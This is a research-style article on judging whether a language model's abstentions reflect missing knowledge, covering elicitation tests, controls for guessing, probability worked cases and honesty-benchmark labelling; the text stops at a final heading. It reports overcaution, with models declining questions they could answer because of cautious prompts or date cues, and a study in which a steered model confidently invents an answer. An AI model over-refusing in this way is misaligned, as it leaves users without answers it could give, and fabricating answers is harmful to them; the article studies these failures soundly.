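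Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, whatever the reasoning contains. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one dataset and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Very long filler helped less, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model gave a wrong name. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the related facts from its own reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed. Meaningless text of similar length didn't help.

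The same mechanism can mislead. On the first dataset, 41.4% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A single failed attempt with thinking is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, so it is worth explicitly telling the model to think step by step.

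A correct answer given with thinking needs a closer look than one given without it, because the model may have worked the answer out rather than recalled it. Calderon and colleagues give an example in which the model makes an educated guess by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous club there, and that the club hosted new bands. If the service shows the reasoning, the assessor can look for such guesses. If it doesn't, consistency is a useful sign of recall. In most of the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across samples. In Gemma 3 models, which only received a prompt to reason step by step, it produced more occasional correct answers but fewer consistent ones, as we would expect from more varied guessing.

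### Supplying the first token

If the model still fails, a tester who controls how the reply begins can supply the first token of the correct answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) call this First-Token Cueing in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They tested it on 16 open-weight models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, using three sets of English trivia and search questions. They left out one-token answers, since the cue would be the whole answer.

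The cue corrected 21.6% to 48.6% of errors, depending on the model, and more than 40% for all but the three weakest models. A random token in the same place made every model less accurate. Uncertainty was also highest at the first token of the answer, which suggests that many errors happen when the model starts its answer with the wrong token.

A cue also narrows the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may say "Paris" without knowing the fact. The problem is worse for the Boardwalk if a model's vocabulary splits the name into "Board" and "walk", because the cue then leaves little to recall. A common first name would be a fairer cue, because thousands of people share it.

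To separate recognition from this kind of hint, Sok and colleagues ran a *crossed-cue control* on four of the models. They used questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely ones. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two locations, and tested each question with its own cue and with its partner's. The main comparison used pairs of cues that the model had given a similar probability of starting its reply. If a cue were only a hint, the model should continue from the right cue and the wrong one with equal confidence.

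All four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance. If a model always does this when it has stored the answer, and does it half the time when it hasn't, these results imply that the models had stored the answers to only 20% to 33% of the questions. The control therefore shows that some answers were stored, but many corrections may still have depended heavily on the hint. Under the same assumptions, continuing the right start more confidently on a single question would have a likelihood ratio of only 2 (1 ÷ 0.5).

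A test without cues gives stronger support. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B reason through each question 16 times. At least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all the model's errors. When a cue succeeds, an assessor might therefore sample more reasoning without the cue and rely on those answers.

### Looking inside the model

With access to the weights, a tester can look for a fact that no prompt brings out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of an answer by how well some score ranks right answers above wrong ones:

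$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

They then compare scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after the model has processed a question and a candidate answer. If the probe ranks answers better than any score based on the outputs, they say the model has *hidden knowledge*.

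One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" by far the highest probability, and the right answer had the higher probability in only three pairs. The right answer ranked higher in five pairs when the model was asked whether each answer was true, and in all eight when the probe was used.

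The study covered about 1,700 questions on four relations chosen because they are hard to guess: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's *K* was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best output-based score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

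For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. Under slightly stricter conditions, the figure was 7.2%. A model may therefore have a fact stored even if it fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

The 9% calls for caution because the researchers had to add the missing answers by hand. They trained the probe on correct answers that were the model's most likely outputs and on wrong answers sampled with high randomness. The probe may therefore have learned partly to give higher scores to clean, plausible names, which would favour an answer copied from a database. One way to check is to add a wrong answer that would be right for another question of the same type, such as a different bus manufacturer. If the probe ranked that answer first nearly as often, the 9% would be little evidence that the model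 had the facts stored.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may be knowledge that needs the right context. If so, a positive probe result is a good reason to keep trying prompts. Until a prompt elicits the fact, it doesn't meet the behavioural test for being stored.

### Controls for guessing

All these tests need an estimate of how often the model would succeed without having stored the fact. The easiest way to get one is to ask the same question about an invented subject. An assessor could make up 20 Manchester bands from 1991 and ask the model where each played its first show. If its most common answer is "the Boardwalk" for six of them, the guessing rate is 30%. If models that have stored the real fact give it as their most common answer 90% of the time, success on the Oasis question has a likelihood ratio of 3. For an answer like "Bobby Paterson", the guessing rate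 may be below 1%, and the ratio would then be above 90.

This works only if the model treats the invented bands as real. If it detects that they don't exist, it may abstain, and the measured guessing rate will be too low. The assessor can avoid this problem by asking a matched model the real question instead. For a recent fact, this can be a similar model released before anyone published the answer. For an older fact, it can be a fully open model, if a careful search of its corpus has not found the fact. But the open model may be weaker than the one under test and worse at guessing.

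The wrong options in a multiple-choice question (the *distractors*) need to be as plausible as the right one. WikiProfile's distractors match the answer in type and level of detail, and some come from the same passage or have similar names. For the Oasis question, the distractors should be other Manchester clubs that hosted new bands in 1991. If the model picks the Boardwalk for 60% of the invented bands instead of about 25%, the distractors are too weak.

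Search tools must be off. Consumer chatbots often search the web without being asked, so a developer service with no tools enabled is safer. A quick check is to ask about last week's news. A correct, specific answer means the model can still look things up. A mention of searching in the model's reasoning is not a reliable sign that search is on, because Gekhman and colleagues often found plans to search in the reasoning even though they had disabled the tool.

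Each extra prompt also gives the model another chance to guess the answer. An assessor who tries 30 prompts and reports only the one that worked has shown very little if the answer is easy to guess. A fair comparison is to run the same 30 prompts on the invented bands and count how often at least one of them produces "the Boardwalk". This is inexpensive, since running all of WikiProfile on a frontier model costs about $500, or less than 25 cents per fact.

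### When every test fails

If the model never names the Boardwalk, it may still have the fact stored in a form these prompts didn't reach. It may also have trained on the fact without learning it, as the nanochat models did with most of the questions their corpus could answer, or learned it and later lost it. A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence that the model doesn't have the fact stored than that it never saw the fact in training.

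Suppose an assessor gives an 80% chance that the corpus stated the fact, and a 50% chance that the model stored it if so. The probability of storage is then 40%. Suppose also that the tests together bring out 90% of stored facts and that nobody could guess this one. The tests could fail in three cases: the model stored the fact but the tests missed it (0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04), the model was exposed to the fact but did not store it (0.4), or the model was never exposed to it (0.2). These probabilities add up to 0.64. After the tests fail, the probability of storage is 0.04 ÷ 0.64, or about 6%, and the probability of exposure is (0.04 + 0.4) ÷ 0.64, or about 69%. The abstention is therefore probably correct by the storage standard but probably still a fault by the exposure standard.

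## Reaching a verdict on one abstention

Checking a date takes minutes, while searching several stand-in corpora for a fact can take days. An assessor with one abstention to judge should start with the checks that are cheap and often decisive:

1. Confirm that the model declined because it lacked the answer.
2. Choose the standard: exposure, storage or expectation.
3. Compare the date of the fact with the model's effective cutoff and release date.
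4. Estimate how often comparable models know a fact this common.
5. Try to draw the fact out of the model with fair prompts.
6. Search stand-in corpora or run membership tests, but only if exposure still matters.

The right standard depends on what the verdict is for. Someone judging the model's honesty needs to know whether the model stored the fact, while someone labelling questions by what the training data contained needs to know whether the model was exposed to it. A customer comparing products only needs to know whether the model could be expected to know the fact, and can stop after comparing it with other models. Under any standard, the assessor can stop once no remaining check could change the verdict.

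### Reasons to decline other than ignorance

Some abstentions are easy to overlook. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave trivia questions to 12 versions of four small open models, telling them to abstain if their chance of being right fell below a stated threshold. More than a third of the abstentions weren't declared in the first sentence of the reply. Researchers also define abstention differently. The grading instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) include replies that point out a problem with the question, while those in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) exclude any best guess, even a hedged one. An assessor should therefore read the whole reply and not rely on a benchmark's label.

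A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) distinguishes missing knowledge from ambiguous questions and from conflicts with human values, a category that includes policy refusals. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous unless the user specifies the 2006 film.

Trained caution is harder to recognise, because a cautious model may abstain even when it can answer correctly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options each. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain and warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry", it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and correctly answered 30.0% of the full set. If its choices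 on the questions it still answered hadn't changed, it must have got about 60% of the others right the first time (33.7 ÷ 56.6). Guessing would have got 25% right, or somewhat more because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question did. At a confidence of 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain. An abstention is therefore evidence of low confidence, but how low depends on the model's threshold.

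The prompt can move that threshold a long way. Moon added one line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". This raised the average abstention rate from 4% to 54% when the prompt had no other rule about when to abstain, and from 20% to 91% when it had a rule to abstain below a 75% chance of being right. OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions under a 50% threshold, although it got 32% of those questions right when told never to abstain. The assessor should check the original prompt, including the system prompt, for such lines before deciding that the model didn't know the answer.

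A date in the question can have a similar effect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which declined to answer 147. All of those concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly every question about such events named a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts, though it got two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the date, not uncertainty, triggered the refusals.

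Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*) gave eight models multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research, with "I abstain from answering" as an option. When the right answer was on the list, two ChatGPT 5.6 models abstained at most 0.2% of the time, three Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The questions are obscure, so some of the high rates may reflect ignorance. But an assessor who doesn't know a model's usual abstention rate can't tell how strongly one abstention suggests that the model doesn't know the answer.

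### What abstention looks like inside a model

Two studies from 2026 examined whether different reasons for declining look different in a model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as they process a prompt. Both used pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether there is a reason to decline, such as a question about an invented novel and the same question about a real one. The researchers averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

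$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x(q_i^{+})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x(q_i^{-})$$

Here *x*(*q*) stands for the activations at the end of prompt *q*, *q*⁺ for a prompt the model should decline, and *q*⁻ for its answerable counterpart. The result, *r*, is an *abstention direction*. The model tends to decline more often when a multiple of *r* is added to its activations and less often when one is subtracted. The cosine similarity of two directions measures their overlap and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

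*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals for safety in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after extra training in refusal. The similarity between the models' internal directions for the two kinds of refusal peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, and the directions differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues suggest that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

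Itai and colleagues found much less overlap in Qwen3-4B. The direction for missing knowledge had a similarity of 0.19 with the direction for human values and 0.16 with the one for ambiguity. The two studies may have got different results because their prompts differed. Son and colleagues matched the two kinds of refusal by topic and format, while Itai and colleagues compared trivia questions with harmful instructions. Itai and colleagues also measured similarity in the layers where steering worked best, rather than where the directions agreed most.

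Even a small overlap had effects. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave an uncertain answer about who had played a character in a film. With the human-values direction subtracted, it confidently named an invented actress. Training that makes a model less likely to refuse on policy grounds might therefore also make it less likely to abstain on factual questions it can't answer. Neither study tested this possibility or any frontier model.

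If a model commits to declining before it settles on a reason, the reason in its reply is weak evidence of the cause. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives another reason to doubt such explanations. In 44 abstentions by models trained with penalties for wrong answers, the explanations were similar whether the model had avoided an error or skipped a question that models with lower penalties often got right.

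### Asking for a best guess

The simplest check is to start a new conversation, ask for a single best guess even if the model is unsure, and ask how likely the guess is to be right. Arguing in the original conversation can make the model abstain more. In an experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), an insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate by 41 percentage points when the evidence was neutral. The user was asking the model to confirm a claim, which may explain part of the increase.

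Suppose the model now answers "the Boardwalk, 40%". If the controls for guessing show the name is hard to guess, the model probably had the fact stored and declined out of caution. Abstaining was a fault by the storage standard, but it may be what the user wanted. For example, a model that is 40% confident should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is three points.

The assessor should check a model's guess before treating it as evidence that the model knew the fact. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B away from declining on 30 questions it had declined before, 23 of its replies were wrong. Moon found that small models reported almost uniformly high confidence, so the assessor should also check whether the model reports less confidence on questions about invented subjects before relying on its confidence figure.

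Other causes call for a change to the question or the prompt:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | ask for the same kind of fact about a harmless subject | the model answers |
| Ambiguity | add the missing year, place or full name | the model answers |
| A date cue | remove the year, if the question stays clear | the model answers |
| An instruction to abstain | remove it from the prompt | the model answers correctly |

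An answer about a different subject shows only that the model will discuss the topic. If the model answers the original question correctly after the assessor removes an instruction, that is also evidence that it has stored the fact.

### A worked case

Suppose a model replies "I don't know" when asked who played bass in the Scottish band Love and Money. The question is clear, no policy forbids answering it, and the fact is old enough to pass the date check. From similar facts and similar models, and after allowing for the abstention, the assessor estimates an 80% chance that the corpus stated the name. If it did, there is a 70% chance that the model stored it. All these inputs are assumptions. They give three possibilities:

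- The model stored the name: 56%.
- The corpus stated it, but the model didn't learn it: 24%.
- The corpus never stated it: 20%.

The assessor then tries a fixed set of fair prompts, including the request for a best guess. Suppose at least one prompt gets the model to give the name for 90% of stored facts and, because of guesses or grading errors, for 3% of facts it hasn't stored.

If the model names Bobby Paterson, the probability that it stored the fact rises to 97%, and the assessor can report a recall failure. The probability that the model stored the fact and gives his name is 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504, compared with 0.44 × 0.03 = 0.013 for the other two cases combined. Corpus evidence would add almost nothing, because a name this hard to guess was almost certainly in the training data if the model can give it.

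If every prompt fails, the three cases have weights of 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.056, 0.24 × 0.97 = 0.233 and 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194. Dividing each by their sum gives 12% for stored, 48% for seen but not learned, and 40% for never seen. Storage is therefore unlikely, though there is still a 60% chance that the model saw the fact in training. An assessor applying only the storage standard can stop here.

An assessor who needs the exposure standard might now run a membership test on a page that names the bassist. A positive result with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 would raise the probability of exposure from 60% to 72% at most. The true increase would be smaller, because the ratio applies to only one page. To see in advance whether a check is worth running, the assessor can work out the ratio needed to reach a given probability. For 90%, it is:

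$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.6/0.4}=6$$

A membership test of this strength can't establish whether the model saw the fact in training. The developer could establish that by searching the actual training corpus, so the assessor should either ask for a search or leave the question open.

### When the starting point decides

The same storage test results mean something different for a famous fact or one newer than the model. The table uses the same 90% and 3% success rates. It assumes a 98% chance that the model has stored who wrote "Wonderwall", and a 0.1% chance that it correctly inferred the winner of an election held after its release.

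| Fact | Stored, before testing | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote "Wonderwall" | 98% | 99.9% | 83% |
| Who played bass in Love and Money | 56% | 97% | 12% |
| Who won an election after the model's release | 0.1% | 3% | 0.01% |

For "Wonderwall", the assessor can stop after estimating how common the fact is. The fact almost certainly appeared in the corpus, comparable models can produce it, and the abstention is very probably a fault by all three standards. If the model still fails every prompt, something other than missing knowledge is most likely blocking the answer, such as a filter on song lyrics or a line in the system prompt.

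For the election, the date check is enough to judge the abstention. A right answer would probably mean a lucky guess, a search tool left on, or a wrong release date.

A fact dated between the model's effective cutoff and its release, such as the June 2024 verdict for Gemma 3 27B, needs the full procedure. The assessor should start from a lower probability and base the controls on equally recent facts.

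### Evidence with a common cause

Much of the evidence about a fact overlaps because it depends on the fact's popularity, so an assessor can't simply multiply the likelihood ratios. A popular fact gets more search hits and page views, is more likely to be in the hidden corpus, and appears there more often, which makes the model more likely to store it.

Suppose half the facts in a set are popular and half are obscure. The model has stored 90% of the popular facts and 30% of the obscure ones, or 60% overall. The assessor has three signs of popularity: many search hits, many page views, and a high popularity rating from another model. Each sign appears for 80% of popular facts and 10% of obscure ones. Within each group, the signs are independent of each other and of whether the model has stored the fact.

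Each sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 3.3 for storage. The table compares multiplying that ratio once per sign with the correct calculation.

| Signs present | Ratios multiplied | Correct probability of storage |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 60% | 60% |
| One | 83% | 83% |
| Two | 94% | 89% |
| Three | 98% | 90% |

The signs show only that the fact is popular, and the model has stored 90% of popular facts. The correct probability that it stored this one therefore can't rise above 90%, however many signs the assessor collects. An assessor who multiplies the ratios expects to be wrong in about one case in 55, but will be wrong in about one in ten.

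To avoid counting popularity twice, the assessor should include it only in the starting estimate and then use only ratios measured on facts of similar popularity. In the Love and Money case, the 90% and 3% should come from questions on similarly well-known bands. If the starting estimate already reflects how many web pages name the bassist, a search that finds those pages again adds no new evidence.

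The storage tests overlap too. A model that refuses to guess will often fail other prompts for the same reason, so the worked case treats the whole set as one test. A stand-in search can still add evidence if it finds pages that state this particular fact, since a popular band may have an obscure bassist. For the strongest models, given the results of Calderon and colleagues, popularity is also a better guide to whether a model will answer than to whether it has stored the fact.

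### Wording the verdict

An assessor who wrongly faults an abstention may lead the developer to train the model to guess. If the assessor wrongly accepts an abstention, users go without an answer the model could have given, and the developer may look for documents it already has. If the assessor leaves the question open, someone has to do more work or manage without a verdict.

Suppose that wrongly finding a fault costs 4 units, missing a fault costs 1, and reporting "undetermined" costs 0.4. If *p* is the probability of a fault, the expected costs are:

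- finding a fault: 4(1 − *p*)
- calling the abstention correct: *p*
- reporting "undetermined": 0.4.

With these penalties, the assessor should call the abstention a fault if *p* is above 90%, call it correct if *p* is below 40%, and otherwise report "undetermined". A medical service, where a wrong guess could do more harm, would set the upper threshold higher.

| Verdict | When to report it |
|---|---|
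| The model did not decline from ignorance | policy or an ambiguous question explains the reply |
| The model could not have known | the fact is newer than the model's release |
| Recall failure | fair prompts draw out a fact that is hard to guess |
| Correct by storage, a fault by exposure | the prompts fail, but strong evidence places the fact in the corpus |
| Correct by storage, exposure undetermined | the prompts fail, and the corpus evidence is weak |
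| Undetermined | the probability lies between the two limits for the chosen standard |

The list leaves out "The model should have known" because that wording doesn't specify a standard. An assessor could write "The model was never trained on this" only after a thorough search of the real corpus, or if the fact is newer than the model. A verdict should also give the exact model version, the probability and the main assumptions behind it. If every prompt had failed in the Love and Money case, the assessor could write, "This version probably has not stored the bassist's name (12% chance that it has), so its abstention was probably correct by the storage standard. Whether its training data contained the name is undetermined (60% chance that it did). Both figures assume that our prompts bring out 90% of stored facts."

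## How honesty benchmarks decide what a model knew

An honesty benchmark has to score thousands of replies automatically, so its makers need a label for every question showing whether a model should have answered or abstained. They get these labels by asking questions that nobody can answer, inventing the things they ask about, sampling the model's own answers, or searching a training corpus. The same "I don't know" can count as honest under one method and as a fault under another.

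### Questions that nobody can answer

The safest labels come from questions whose answers no model could have. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. In its opening example, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer. The researchers also made some by deleting everything before the final question in maths problems.

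Abstaining on such questions is correct by the exposure, storage and expectation standards alike, so nobody has to check a corpus to label them. But the labels don't cover ordinary factual questions, which require a different ability. A model has to detect missing information in the question to abstain correctly about the dog, but a gap in its own knowledge to abstain correctly about the first Oasis show, and it may be good at one and bad at the other.

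These labels are wrong when a question turns out to be answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset because many of its questions could be answered without the passage they supposedly depended on. Their labels for outdated facts have a different weakness. They compared the October and December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions, which fall on either side of the latest training cutoff among their models. They labelled a question "should abstain" if its answer had changed between the two versions. But a model that learned the old answer has no sign that the answer is out of date, except that the subject often changes. The label also stops applying to later models, since one trained in 2026 could have learned the December answer.

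Expiry is a bigger problem for HoneSet, a dataset of 930 requests that a text-only model without tools can't fulfil (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *HonestLLM*). One request is for the live subscriber count of a YouTube channel, which an assistant with web search can now look up. Many models also accept the images and audio that HoneSet treats as out of reach. Gao and colleagues point out that models differ in what they know, and that only one trained on the right historical data could name the mayor of Chicago in 1895. HoneSet avoids this problem by testing limits that text-only models shared, so it leaves out the questions for which the training data matters.

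A benchmark made up only of unanswerable questions also gives full marks to a model that declines everything. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) controls for this in one of its four categories, in which the researchers withhold a value from the context. When they restored the value, the models usually answered, so its absence does seem to have caused the abstentions. The other three categories, which include events after the cutoff, have no such controls.

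### Invented names

A second way to guarantee that a model can't know something is to make it up. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this in *HalluLens*. For animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, they recombined words from real names to produce new ones, such as "Penapis lusitanica", and checked the results against the databases that the real names came from. For businesses, events and products, they had language models invent names, then searched the web to confirm that nothing had that name. They counted a reply as a *false acceptance* if it treated the invented thing as real.

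| Model | Recombined names | Names invented by language models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |

The labels in both columns are almost certainly right, except for the occasional recombined name that happens to belong to a real species missing from the database. Yet GPT-4o's failure rate is more than three times as high in one column as in the other. This may be partly because recombined names contain real words, which make them look like the names of obscure species. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the way the researchers made the names may not explain the whole gap. A single figure for how often a model accepts invented things therefore depends heavily on which ones the testers used.

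*PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones. That would justify using invented names to compare how cautious models are. It wouldn't be enough to label a question about a real but obscure band as known or unknown, because a model may have stored the answer, which is impossible when the band is invented.

For real facts, HalluLens instead assumes that the tested models trained on Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues had a language model write 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages and counted every abstention as a *false refusal*. This applies the exposure standard without searching the training data. By this count, Llama 3.1 8B falsely refused 83.1% of the questions and GPT-4o 4.1%.

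But 48.4% of the answers the Llama model gave were wrong. If it answered the questions it was surest of, it would have done even worse on the rest, and most of its "false" refusals were probably correct by the storage standard.

### The model's own answers

The third method produces a separate set of labels for each model. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B Chat. They labelled a question "known" only if all ten contained the right answer, which made 54.95% of their 11,313 test questions "unknown". The model was supposed to abstain on those and answer the others.

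Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used the same method with a much lower threshold of one right answer in ten. They judged models by their answers rather than their knowledge because most developers hide their pretraining data, and because even a model that fits its data perfectly may be unable to use a fact flexibly when someone asks about it. They call their approximation "far from perfect".

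The threshold strongly affects whether a question passes. If each sample is independently right with probability *p*, a question passes the strict test with probability *p*<sup>10</sup> and the lenient one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Chance that one sample is right | "Known" if all ten are right | "Known" if at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | almost 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
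| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Under the strict test, a model that is right nine times out of ten will usually be told to abstain. If a model picks at random from 20 Manchester clubs, the lenient test will still count it as knowing where Oasis first played 40% of the time. Cheng and colleagues treat the threshold as a choice between caution and helpfulness, which is reasonable when training an assistant. It works less well in a benchmark, because moving the threshold reclassifies honest replies as dishonest even though the model hasn't changed.

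Whatever the threshold, these labels are closer to the storage standard than to the exposure standard, but they rely only on ordinary questions, so a fact that the model can produce only in its original context counts as unknown. The WikiProfile results suggest that such facts are common even for frontier models. A benchmark that uses sampling to label facts would accept abstentions on many of them, so it can't detect the recall failures that are perhaps most important for it to measure.

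Classifying a fact as "unknown" because the model fails a question about it is circular. If post-training damages the model's recall, the model fails more questions, more facts become "unknown", and abstentions that would have been faults before the damage become correct.

Labels made from one model's answers don't suit another model. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on labels from its own answers, it wrongly declined 19.2% of all test questions. The figure rose to 27.7% with labels from Mistral's answers and 36.4% with labels from Baichuan's. Those two sets contained more "I don't know" examples, which may account for much of the increase.

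*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that fine-tuning models to abstain can make them too cautious or too ready to make things up, and bases its labels on the model's internal beliefs instead. These labels could in principle identify known facts that ordinary questions miss, but they require access to the model's weights and have the same uncertainties as probes.

### Searching the training corpus

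The fourth method goes back to the documents. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, used it to sort wrong answers into three types:

- Type A: the corpus contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the corpus contained the wrong fact, or a statement that is misleading out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contained neither.

An error can be both A and B if the documents disagree. The same search could also label abstentions. Under the exposure standard, abstaining would be wrong if the corpus contained the correct fact and right otherwise, including when the corpus contained only an incorrect answer.

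In one task, models named the wrong college for US senators, though the right one was often in the corpus (type A). In another, they imported Python packages that don't exist. Of 73 package names that OLMo invented, 28 appeared in its training data (type B), sometimes because a programmer had used the name for a private file.

OLMo was the only model in these case studies with a public corpus. For Llama models, the researchers searched C4 instead, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They acknowledge that this limits the accuracy of their attributions. A type C label for GPT-4 means that the fact was missing from OpenWebText, which is weak evidence that OpenAI's corpus lacked it.

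"Contained the correct fact" can also be a loose description. One task asks about a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Ravichander and colleagues called an invented meeting type A if the corpus gave both people's dates of birth and death. A reader could work out from such a corpus that the two never met, but the corpus doesn't state it.

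TIP-TriviaQA, which Kusuma and colleagues released in January 2026, avoids both problems. They tested Pythia-12B, whose training corpus (a deduplicated version of the Pile) is public, and they required a document that directly supplies the answer. They labelled TriviaQA questions in two stages:

1. GPT-4o mini picks out the key names and dates in the question. A keyword search finds documents that contain these and an accepted answer, and Llama 3.1 8B reads up to 100 of them. If it judges one sufficient, the question is *answerable*. If it rejects 100 and more remain, the researchers discard the question, which happened less than 1% of the time.
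2. For the questions still without support, a second search looks for passages with a similar meaning, and the same judge reads the closest ten. If it rejects them all, the question is *unanswerable*.

The test set has 10,672 answerable questions and 594 unanswerable ones. Ten university students checked 700 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 82.8% of them. On the 200 decisions that two students checked, the two agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement with the judge comes from cases that are hard for people too.

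The 82.8% figure applies to single documents, not to labels. The judge reads up to 110 documents for one question, and each one adds a chance of finding support that isn't there.

Searches can also miss support. One sample question in the keyword prompt is about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on "10th December 1993", and the prompt extracts the date in that form. An American page with "December 10, 1993" might not match, leaving only the second search to find it. The unanswerable group is so small that if the two searches together missed 1% of the facts stated in the corpus, about 108 of the 594 unanswerable labels, or 18%, would be wrong.

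One way to estimate such errors would be to count how many of the 594 questions Pythia answers correctly, as Gu and colleagues did with nanochat. The benchmark instead marks every answer to an unanswerable question wrong, even if the answer is correct.

### What RETAIN's score measures

Kusuma and colleagues used the benchmark to compare several ways of making Pythia more honest. Three of them show the range:

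- *Prompting* simply tells the model to reply "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer.
- *R-Tuning* fine-tunes the model to report whether it is sure of its answer, using the corpus labels as the target.
- *RETAIN*, the researchers' own method, searches the Pile each time someone asks a question. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia checks whether any of the ten closest passages is sufficient. If none is, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, a second fine-tuned copy reads the first suitable passage and answers.

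In the table, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of answerable questions that it gets right. F1 combines the two. The last column is an estimate from the other figures. For example, R-Tuning's recall implies 4,398 right answers. Dividing that by its precision gives about 11,257 answers in all, so the model left only about ten of the 11,266 questions unanswered.

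| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 30.3% | 31.3% | 30.8 | about 220 |
| R-Tuning | 39.1% | 41.2% | 40.1 | about 10 |
| RETAIN | 62.8% | 54.9% | 58.6 | about 1,950 |

R-Tuning beats prompting by more than nine points because it got more answers right. It hardly ever abstained, so the gain can't have come from recognising what it didn't know. The training labels are a likely reason for its confidence. About 95% of the training questions were answerable, so nearly every example trained the model to express certainty, even about facts it had never learned.

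RETAIN does abstain, but it says "I don't know" when a search finds nothing, and it has a passage to read when it answers correctly. The gain therefore doesn't show that Pythia recognises the limits of its own knowledge any better. Giving the prompted model the retrieved passages, with no extra training, alone raised F1 from 30.8 to 40.0. Adding the check for sufficient passages raised it to 46.6, and training the copy that answers raised it to 58.6.

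The search isn't a reliable guide to exposure either. RETAIN abstained on about 1,950 questions, but only 594 questions in the benchmark were unanswerable. It therefore abstained on more than 1,350 questions whose answers the benchmark's own, more thorough search had found in the corpus. F1 rose to 68.3 when the researchers supplied the right passage from the Pile for every answerable question.

RETAIN also declined 87.6% of the requests in HoneSet, far more than the other methods. This is to be expected, because it answers only when it finds a supporting document, and no page in the Pile gives current facts such as today's subscriber count. This is useful for developers who want fewer invented answers, but testing whether a model can identify what it has stored requires running it without the search.

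### The 94.7% figure

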